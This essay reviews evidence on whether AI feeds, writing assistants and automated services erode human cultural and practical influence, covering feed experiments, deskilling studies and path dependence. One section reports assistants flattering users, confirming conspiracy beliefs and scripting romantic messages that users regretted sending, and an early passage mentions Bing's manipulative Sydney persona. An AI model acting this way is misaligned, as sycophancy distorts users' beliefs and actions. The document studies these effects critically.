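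An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody, sometimes manipulative persona that users of Microsoft's Bing Chat encountered in early 2023. Nobody had designed it. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the persona entered the training data of later models. Researchers then found that models from other companies could behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. People spread Sydney because it was entertaining, but it persisted partly because software could easily reproduce it.

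*Memetic Capture* defines cultural displacement in terms of AI agents, but services can also loosen the limit that human sharing places on how far an idea spreads. Suppose 100 people read a false health tip, and every 100 readers pass it on to 60 others. The tip dies out after reaching about 250 people. If a ranking service whose only goal is to fill the next slot in a feed also shows the tip to 30 new people for every 100 readers, it reaches 1,000. If the service shows it to 50 instead of 30, the tip keeps spreading until it runs out of new readers.

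AI services don't entirely remove the limit on the spread of harmful beliefs, because only people follow health tips or creeds. A belief that killed everyone who held it would still run out of believers, but AI services could spread it to far more people before the harm became obvious.

### Judging a culture by its own standards

Culture also shapes the preferences by which people judge it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. *Memetic Capture* calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing" for this reason. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but they may not notice when a feed changes their tastes, because they then judge the feed by their new tastes. The paper concludes that boycotts, elections and public consultations are not enough,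 because they rely on people recognising the problem.

This is somewhat exaggerated, since parents, teachers and politicians have complained about social media for years. Randomised experiments also avoid part of the difficulty, because they don't rely on people noticing a change. If researchers split people with similar views into two groups and change the feed of only one, the other group shows what the first would probably have thought without the change. But the comparison can't show whose views are better, or detect a change that has already affected everybody.

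### What feeds do to people's opinions

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranked ones. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less abusive language. Yet their political attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or reduced content from like-minded sources, found no effect on polarisation either.

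A later experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. It randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. As on Facebook, switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no effect on political views. But among the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several issues. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

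Turning the ranking on changed whom people followed, so switching back to the chronological feed would not have restored their old feeds. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists, and some users began to follow conservative ones. At the end of the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

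Neither party loyalty nor hostility towards the other party changed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently from those who kept the default. It is unclear whether anyone intended the political tilt. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the platform's ranking already favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

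Researchers can also change feeds deliberately to test the effects of particular content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) reports an experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, that used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. A language model identified posts expressing attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

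People who saw fewer of the posts rated the other party about 2 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated it about 2.5 degrees colder. Each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they were giving the answers the researchers wanted, and it shows that someone who controls a feed can change people's feelings without their noticing.

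*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether such changes would last by trying five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. One ranking favoured posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to find valuable, and another added reliable news. Together the rankings reduced polarisation by only 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a company doesn't necessarily lose its audience by making its feed less divisive.

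All these experiments changed what individual users saw but left the rest of the platform as it was. If a company changed the ranking for everyone, writers would also adapt to what it promoted, so Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about this adaptation, which an experiment on a few thousand users can't measure.

### What assistants do to writing

A writing assistant can change what people say as well as how they say it. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had configured to favour one side. Those people argued for that side more often, and in a survey afterwards their opinions had moved in the same direction.

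Assistants can also make different people's writing more alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI further trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more similar to each other and less varied in content, but those written with GPT-3 were not. The similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied, since the sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as those in essays written alone. This suggests that how developers tune a model affects the variety of writing more than whether people write with one.

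Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that people who received story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers considered more creative, particularly if the writers were less creative to begin with. But the stories also resembled each other more, which left readers with less variety even though each writer had a good reason to use the AI.

Suppose every writer takes a share f of the points in an essay from an assistant that makes the same points to everyone. If someone picks one point at random from each of two essays, the chance that both came from the assistant is f². That is 9% if writers take 30% of their points from the assistant, and 49% if they take 70%. In this simple model, if the share rose steadily, writing would become more alike slowly at first and then faster.

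These experiments used models that are now several generations old, on short tasks that mattered little to the participants. Newer assistants could offer each writer different ideas, which would reduce the similarity, or they could write whole texts, which would probably increase it.

### What happens when people ask for advice

The most extensive evidence on advice comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

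The paper defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she doesn't believe that. It might also draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she submits because she has no time to rewrite it. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered under this definition.

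Conversations rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the paper mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. Claude models filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a test, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is fairly lenient, since a rating of "severe" would pass even if a person considered the conversation moderate.

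| What may be distorted | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the assistant for moral judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

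The signs in the last column included expressions of regret and actions people took because of false beliefs. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never come back to tell the assistant. Conversations that carry a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, there would be about 76,000 of them daily.

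The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In the conversations that distorted beliefs, the assistant rarely made things up. More often it agreed too readily with what the user already thought, for example by responding "CONFIRMED" to a user who suspected a conspiracy. It also told users that their partners were narcissists and wrote romantic messages for them to send word for word. Some users who sent such messages regretted it immediately, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me".

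Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. But people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different kinds of people may have started giving ratings. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the release alone to explain.

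Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to others. They also liked conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs, but disliked those in which they had acted against their values, presumably because many already regretted it. A company that trained its assistant purely on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Anthropic doesn't train on ratings alone. When the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score possible answers, choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed how common disempowering answers were.

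The paper has no comparison group, which makes its results hard to interpret. Friends also tell each other that an ex-boyfriend is a narcissist, and people found their suspicions confirmed in horoscopes and internet forums long before chatbots existed. The experiments the paper cites help a little. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to repair a conflict after talking to an AI that flattered them. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off in the long run.

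*Who's in Charge?* uses teams of people and AI to connect these private conversations to gradual disempowerment. If such teams outperform people working alone, and their work systematically reflects values their human members don't hold, important economic and cultural work could drift away from what people want. Repeated distortions could also leave individuals living in circumstances they would not have chosen. Both steps are plausible, but the paper doesn't compare the values reflected in these teams' work with those reflected in work people do alone. Situational disempowerment is also different from a loss of influence over institutions. A prisoner may see her situation clearly and act on her values without having any such influence, while a badly misinformed billionaire may have a great deal.

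### When models learn from the people they advise

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest how individual conversations could together change the whole culture. Language models learn people's opinions from their writing and feedback, then repeat those opinions to millions of users, whose later writing and feedback train the next models. Qiu and colleagues predict that this loop will eventually make people agree on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

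In the model, N − 1 people and one assistant try to estimate the same quantity, such as how much money a new tax would raise. Each person keeps collecting imperfect evidence and tells the assistant what she currently believes. The assistant combines everyone's beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and reports the result, to which each person gives a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Each person mistakenly treats the assistant's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes her own opinion. This makes her more confident, and the assistant then learns from her increased confidence.

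Each trip around this loop multiplies the confidence already in it by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the result is 1 or less, new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. If it is greater than 1, confidence in old opinions grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the group settles on whatever its early evidence suggested. With 100 people and one assistant, the result exceeds 1 when both weights exceed 0.1.

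The theorem shows only that the group won't end up with exactly the right answer. If people's early mistakes are independent, most of them may cancel out in a large group, leaving the final answer very close to the truth. The loop is more dangerous when many people start with the same misconception. The basic model assumes that trust stays constant and that people don't talk to each other. But people would probably trust an assistant less after it had misled them, and Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking could also weaken the loop.

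The researchers then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each with an opinion on a controversial question from an online forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy whose only information was the group's opinions. On all four questions tested, opinions converged near one end of the range over 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language. However, the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and language models may defer more easily than people do.

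The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of messages that 167,000 people had sent to ChatGPT models through another website. They measured how varied the ideas were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5, although the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

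These declines could have causes other than a feedback loop. An updated model might give less varied answers because of how its developers tuned it, as happened with InstructGPT, or users might send it different requests. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the declines and call the evidence early-stage.

### Small effects, free choice and wider access

Most of the measured effects are small, which is the simplest reason to doubt that services are taking over culture. Small changes can still matter for a whole society if they go in the same direction. X's ranked feed moved people who switched to it by about 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure of views on policy and current events. If opinions follow a bell curve and a question divides the public evenly, a shift of that size among everyone would change the split to about 55–45. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations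 would change it to about 51–49. Such changes could decide a close referendum, though nobody has shown that they accumulate from year to year.

People also choose to open X or ask Claude about their marriage, and the users who followed conservative activists presumably found them interesting. It would be patronising to treat every change of mind as a loss of influence. But choosing a service doesn't give people control over what it does. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, the ranked feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow. Ranking therefore partly overrode their explicit choices. Users could switch to the chronological feed, but 76% of participants had been using the ranked one, which was the default.

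AI may also give people access to more ideas. It can translate a foreign newspaper, explain a scientific paper to someone without a degree, or help a person with little education write to a politician. The growing variety of ideas among GPT-3.5 users is consistent with this, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to use the model for more things. AI can correct false beliefs too. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

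That experiment is encouraging, but the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the conspiracy theories. In the Claude conversations, an overly agreeable assistant sometimes strengthened such beliefs. Whether AI advice spreads truth or error thus depends heavily on how developers train and instruct the model, which gives them considerable cultural influence even when they don't intend to use it.

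### Measuring and governing cultural influence

*Memetic Capture* proposes that governments act before AI changes the preferences people would use to judge it. The proposal begins with an index of human cultural influence, a weighted average of four measures: how much popular culture people create, how much of its distribution they control, how much they interact with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed seats for minorities and indigenous peoples, would set binding priorities. Regulators would turn these priorities into rules for AI companies, and an international body would coordinate their work.

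The paper overstates the case for urgency. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already proved capable of radicalising politics and changing election results, but the feed experiments found mostly small effects on attitudes and sometimes none.

The index also measures how much people take part in culture, not how much they influence it. Musicians might write every popular song in a country but write them all to suit a ranking algorithm. Averaging can also hide a loss of influence. With equal weights, a country that scores 90% for creation, 10% for distribution and 80% on each of the other two measures gets 65% overall. So does a country that scores 40% for creation, 80% for distribution and 70% on each of the other two, although people there decide most of what reaches an audience.

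*Memetic Capture* partly avoids this by requiring a review if any of the four measures falls by more than a set amount within a year. But a gradual decline could escape the rule. If the limit were 5 percentage points, a measure could fall by 4 points a year, from 80% to 40% in a decade, without triggering a review. The proposal also includes fixed warning levels that would trigger a review of the assemblies' priorities, and these would protect better against slow change than the yearly limit.

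A deeper problem is that if a culture has already changed what its members want, an assembly drawn from them will share those altered preferences. The paper proposes starting early and requiring the assemblies' approval before companies release new kinds of cultural AI. With that power, the assemblies could delay a translation tool or a satirical chatbot as well as a manipulative companion. A government that gained control of them would have a ready-made system of censorship, an example of the burden shifting that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

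Some of the narrower proposals look more practical. Companion apps would have to tell people they are talking to AI, and could not exploit loneliness to keep them talking. This would address a risk, since about one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. Requiring diverse output also makes sense, but the proposed audits of training data could miss the reason outputs are so similar. GPT-3 and InstructGPT learned from largely the same text, but only InstructGPT, which was tuned on human feedback, made essays more alike. Regulators would learn more by giving a model the same request many times and comparing the answers.

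Randomised experiments could also show how a service changes people's beliefs, and no official would have to decide which beliefs are good. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run these experiments on their own chatbots, and that outside researchers use browser extensions to alter a chatbot's answers, much as Piccardi and colleagues altered feeds. Companies could also ask some users in their existing A/B tests what they believe before and after the test, and publish the results.

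## Whether services make the loss slower and easier to reverse

Finding out that a service distorts people's beliefs or refuses valid claims helps only if people can still change the service or do without it. Both should be easier with a collection of AI services than with one powerful agent. Engineers have to fit each service into a particular workflow, which takes time. Its owner can test it, replace it or switch it off without touching the others. A service that pursues nothing beyond its task has no reason to prevent this. Drexler's model implies these advantages, and they are real for a single service, but they are less certain for an organisation that relies on dozens of services and no longer employs the people who used to do the work.

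### How fast services spread

An insurer that buys a service to assess water damage has to connect it to the policy database, test it on old claims and teach staff how to use the results. An AI agent could skip much of this by logging in, opening the same screens and reading the same manual as a new employee. Suppose an office does 40 kinds of task. If each service takes three months to set up and the office can manage two at a time, automating everything takes five years. If an agent needs six months of security checks and then learns four tasks a month, the same work takes 16 months.

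Companies seem to find specialised tools hard to fit into their work. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that about 40% of organisations had deployed general chatbots such as ChatGPT. It found that 60% had looked into task-specific AI tools but only 5% had brought them into regular use, often because the tools fitted poorly with daily work. These figures are rough, because they come from interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 managers.

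Agents have spread slowly inside companies too. In a mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up AI agents somewhere, but no more than 10% said so for any one function, such as marketing. Consumers moved much faster in 2026, when millions set up Meta's Muse within weeks. They don't need a security department's approval to get help with shopping. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from the organisation adopting the AI, and agents don't avoid all of it.

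Services can also spread quickly where the workflow hardly has to change. Between October 2022 and February 2023, the US Veterans Health Administration gave 42 of its facilities a device that marks possible growths on the screen doctors already watch during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rose by about 4 percentage points at those facilities and fell slightly at 97 facilities without the device. The agency then decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which have about 155 endoscopy units and perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. The agency tested the service before relying on it, and the case also shows that a single purchasing decision can change how a whole national network works.

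Services are slower to adopt mainly while people do the work of fitting them, and the time this takes may also shrink, because AI can now write much of the software that connects one program to another. If fitting a service took two weeks instead of three months, the office with 40 tasks would need only about nine months, less than it would need with the agent.

### Who objects when a service is switched off

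People may defend a service even though it won't defend itself. When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained about losing GPT-4o, which some thought of as a friend. The company brought it back for paying customers within days. Suppliers also want to keep their contracts, and managers don't want to give up savings they promised. The Australian government kept Robodebt going for years.

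Even an owner who wants to take work back from a service may find that people have lost the skill to do it, that the staff and records are gone, that other services depend on that service, or that competitors won't do the same.

### Whether people lose the skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, comes from colonoscopy, which doctors use to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. From then on, the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

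Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the tool concentrate less when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when AI was helping.

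The study was observational and compared two periods, so anything else that changed over the winter could explain the result. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but adjusting for age and sex made little difference. Other changes are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

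Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of the searching. She also thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably remain despite the adjustments.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, down from 28% without AI before the tool arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. The same tool had raised detection by about a fifth in an earlier randomised trial, so the rate should have risen well above 28%. Something apparently lowered detection whether the tool was on or off. Doctors may have become less attentive, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

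Later studies are more reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 4,712 similar patients over three years and found no decline in adenoma detection in examinations without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas seemed to improve. However, doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

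*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested reversal more directly by taking the tool away again. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a rougher measure than adenoma detection. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before they had the tool, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then 36.3%, but the last figure reflects a different mix of patients, and after adjustment for this their detection rate was about the same as before they had the tool.

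Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. The trial was too small to settle this, since its results for experienced doctors are also compatible with a lasting fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. Still, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study, so the case for a rapid and lasting loss among experienced doctors is weak.

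It would be a bigger problem if people never learned the skill, because they would have to start from the beginning with a teacher, whereas someone who is out of practice may recover within weeks. All the doctors in the Norwegian trial had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, but Jason Dominitz, who led the study of American veterans' hospitals, wonders whether future trainees will learn to look for the tool's green boxes instead of polyps. Experiments in schools suggest that AI tools can impede learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with a version of GPT-4 that readily gave answers did 17% worse in a later exam without it than pupils who had practised alone. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers largely avoided the harm.

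### An office that stops hiring

Organisations can lose a skill even if no individual does, because the people who have it leave. For example, an office of 200 caseworkers might hand benefit decisions to a service, dismissing nobody but no longer hiring. If 15% of the remaining staff leave each year, 200 × 0.85ⁿ caseworkers remain after n years, which is 170 after one year and about 89 after five.

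Suppose a new caseworker needs two years of training, during which they cost $80,000 a year and take up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time. For simplicity, assume that nobody else leaves once the office decides to return to human decisions.

| | Return after one year | Return after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced caseworkers left | 170 | 89 |
| Replacements needed | 30 | 111 |
| Trainees per experienced caseworker | 0.18 | 1.25 |
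| Cost of paying the trainees for two years | $4.8 million | $17.8 million |
| Share of the old workload people can handle during training | 81% | 31% |

The bill is nearly four times as high after five years as after one, but the last row may matter more. If the office returns by choice, the service can keep deciding cases while the trainees learn, but if a court has just ruled the service unlawful, the office has to manage without it. It could do that with some overtime after one year, whereas after five it would leave more than two-thirds of the old workload undone for two years.

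The table is optimistic in some ways. If 15% of experienced staff kept leaving each year during the training, the office would need 77 trainees after one year and 136 after five. The workload may also have grown, because an office that can decide a case for a few cents has less reason to limit how many it reviews. And the records may have become less useful for teaching new caseworkers judgement. A caseworker's file might explain that she accepted a late form because the applicant was in hospital, while the service may have stored only a score.

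After 20 years, about eight of the original caseworkers would be left. The office would then effectively have to build a new profession, unless it could find people elsewhere who still did the work.

### Replacing the parts without changing the whole

Economists speak of "path dependence" when present arrangements depend on past choices, including choices made for reasons that no longer apply. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) used the idea to explain the standard typewriter keyboard. The inventor had arranged the keys partly to stop the metal arms of an early machine from jamming. By the 1890s, newer designs had removed that problem. But the first touch typists had learned on QWERTY machines, so offices bought those machines, and new typists therefore learned QWERTY.

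David identified three conditions for this kind of "lock-in": the typist's skill had to match the machine, a keyboard layout became more useful as more people adopted it, and typists couldn't easily unlearn what they knew. He also noticed that changing a machine's keyboard was becoming cheaper while retraining typists was becoming more expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

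With AI services, the same difference in cost could work against people. When a claims service makes mistakes, fixing or replacing the software will usually cost less than rebuilding a department of claims adjusters. A company that responds sensibly to each failure could therefore get a better service every time and never return the work to people.

Railways are a closer parallel to a chain of linked services. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, more than half of the world's routes use rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. This gauge comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, and engineers have usually favoured a wider one. It has outlasted all the original equipment because track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit whatever is still there. An insurer can likewise replace its claims-sorting program at any time, provided the new one produces output that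 the next program in the chain can use. It can eventually replace every program without changing how the chain as a whole treats claimants.

Handing a whole chain of tasks back to people is also harder than handing back one. Suppose ten services depend on one another, and people have a 90% chance of being able to take over each one. If these chances are independent, people have only a 35% chance of being able to run the entire chain.

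The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a market can settle on the worse of two techniques, using payoffs that Puffert reproduces. Technique A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 after every ten adoptions. Technique B starts at 4 but gains 3 after every ten. Each newcomer chooses A because it is worth more at the time. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those adopters had chosen it instead.

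These payoffs also make switching more expensive the longer it is delayed. At the start, someone who wanted everybody to use B would have to compensate the first 20 adopters, at a total cost of 63, after which B would be at least as attractive as A. If they waited until 90 people had adopted A, they would have to compensate 50 newcomers, at a total cost of about 383, and the existing users of A would still be using it.

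Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, think other economists have made too much of such examples. They argue that the past often influences the present harmlessly, and that in other cases people made a choice that turned out badly but couldn't have known better at the time. In their view, the market has failed only if a better outcome was feasible and people knew about it. They doubt that this happens often, because someone could usually profit by correcting the mistake. The owner of technique B, for example, could pay the 63 and recover it later through higher prices. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the keyboard story. According to Puffert, they found that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout came from dubious experiments, and they cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most.

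On this view, an arrangement that is expensive to change isn't necessarily inefficient. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the usual test: whether the present value of the gain exceeds the cost of switching. At an interest rate of 5%, the caseworkers' office would need to gain $240,000 a year to justify reversing the automation after one year, but nearly $890,000 a year to justify reversing it after five. If the gain is $500,000 a year, the office should reverse the automation after one year but keep it after five.

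Puffert replies that people often have to choose a technique before anyone knows how well it will work, so they can't correct a mistake in time. He adds that path dependence determines who wins and who loses, which Liebowitz and Margolis's categories leave out. This second reply matters more for human influence, because the office's calculation includes its own costs and savings but not the influence that claimants have lost. Staying automated could be efficient for the office and still leave claimants with no one they can persuade.

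### Competitors who don't go back

A company that returns work to people may also have higher costs than competitors that don't. How much this matters depends on the work's share of the product's cost. Suppose a person handles a claim for $60 and a service does it for $1. If one in ten customers makes a claim each year, going back to people adds $5.90 to the average policy, or about 0.6% of a $1,000 premium. An insurer could easily survive that increase and might even advertise that people handle its claims. A translation agency is in a much worse position because the delegated work is most of what it sells. If it went back to translating everything by hand, it might have to charge many times what its rivals do.

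Competitors can sometimes solve this problem by changing together. Most railways in the American South used a wider gauge than those in the North until 1886, when they agreed on a date to change. Over two days, their crews moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track. A law could set such a date for every insurer in a country. But the railways all gained from being able to run trains through to the North, whereas each insurer would gain from being the only one to stay automated. The law also wouldn't bind foreign competitors.

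### Organisations that have taken work back

Some organisations have quickly reversed decisions to replace staff with AI. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it was cutting 45 customer service jobs, saying an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The workers' union said calls were increasing. The bank apologised a month later and let the workers keep their jobs.

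England reversed an automated decision even faster in 2020. With exams cancelled because of the pandemic, the exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and lowered nearly 40% of them. Four days after students received their results, the government dropped the model and used the teachers' grades wherever they were higher. It could do this because schools had already submitted a grade for every student.

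A trial period can make it very easy to go back. Zhou reports that her endoscopy unit at Stanford tried an AI tool for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the tool and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, so the unit didn't keep it.

The payments company Klarna reversed only part of its automation of customer service. It had largely stopped hiring, and said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a human, but the assistant continued to handle most enquiries.

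The fast reversals all happened while the people or their work were still available. This complicates the argument that services are safer because they spread slowly. A slow handover gives an organisation more time to change its mind, but it also gives experienced people more time to leave. If the Australian bank had shrunk its call centre over ten years by not replacing staff who left, it could not have undone the decision in a month. Slow automation is easier to reverse only if people use the extra time to check how it is going.

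### When a loss counts as permanent

A loss of influence can be hard and slow to reverse without being permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki define disempowerment as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of restoring it. They describe these conditions with two quantities. H is how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 to 1. Q is the probability that people will keep or regain their influence, given the process under way. H can be low while Q is high, as in a country under temporary emergency rule.

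The caseworkers' office fits this description on a small scale. After five years people decide few cases, but 89 of them still know how, and restoring the rest would cost $17.8 million. Even after 20 years, the skill might survive somewhere else. The US Naval Academy cut its course on navigating by the stars in 1998, but the US Merchant Marine Academy kept teaching the subject. The Naval Academy brought lessons back in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

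Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims a loss is permanent has to explain why the means of restoring influence would remain unavailable. Lost skills are a poor explanation on their own, since people can relearn them from books, old records or each other. Competition and concentrated power are better explanations. People who want the work returned to humans may lack the power to order the change, and those who have that power may profit from leaving things as they are.

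H and Q are also connected, because most ways of restoring influence, such as voting, striking, suing or spending money, are forms of influence. If labour's share of income collapsed, for example, workers could hardly strike to get their jobs back. A long period of low influence could therefore make recovery less likely.

Sienicki and Sienicki set no threshold for what counts as "realistic" in the definition. A return that required every large economy to act on the same day would be possible in principle, but few people would call it realistic. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about an automated economy and still disagree about whether its people were permanently disempowered.

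### Keeping the ability to return

Organisations could practise doing the work without AI, but it is unclear how much practice they would need. After the tool arrived, the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI, far more practice than any drill would provide, yet they found fewer adenomas in those examinations than before. If they had lost skill, an annual exercise would be nearly useless. If they were only paying less attention, they might do better in an emergency, when they would know the tool would not be back the next day.

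In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well despite little practice, but many struggled to keep track of their position without a map display or to recognise a failed instrument. Drills for working without software should therefore include the thinking it normally does, as well as the routine steps. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes testing clinicians periodically on comparable cases without AI. It also warns against judging clinicians by their everyday results, because they get the most AI help with the hardest cases, which can make that help look more harmful than it is.

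Keeping some of the staff costs more but protects more. The office could keep 20 of its 200 caseworkers for $1.6 million a year, give them a random tenth of the cases, and hire about three people a year to replace those who leave. If each caseworker could train two newcomers at a time, the office would have 60 caseworkers after two years and 180 after four. The office could also use the random cases to measure how often the service and an experienced caseworker disagree.

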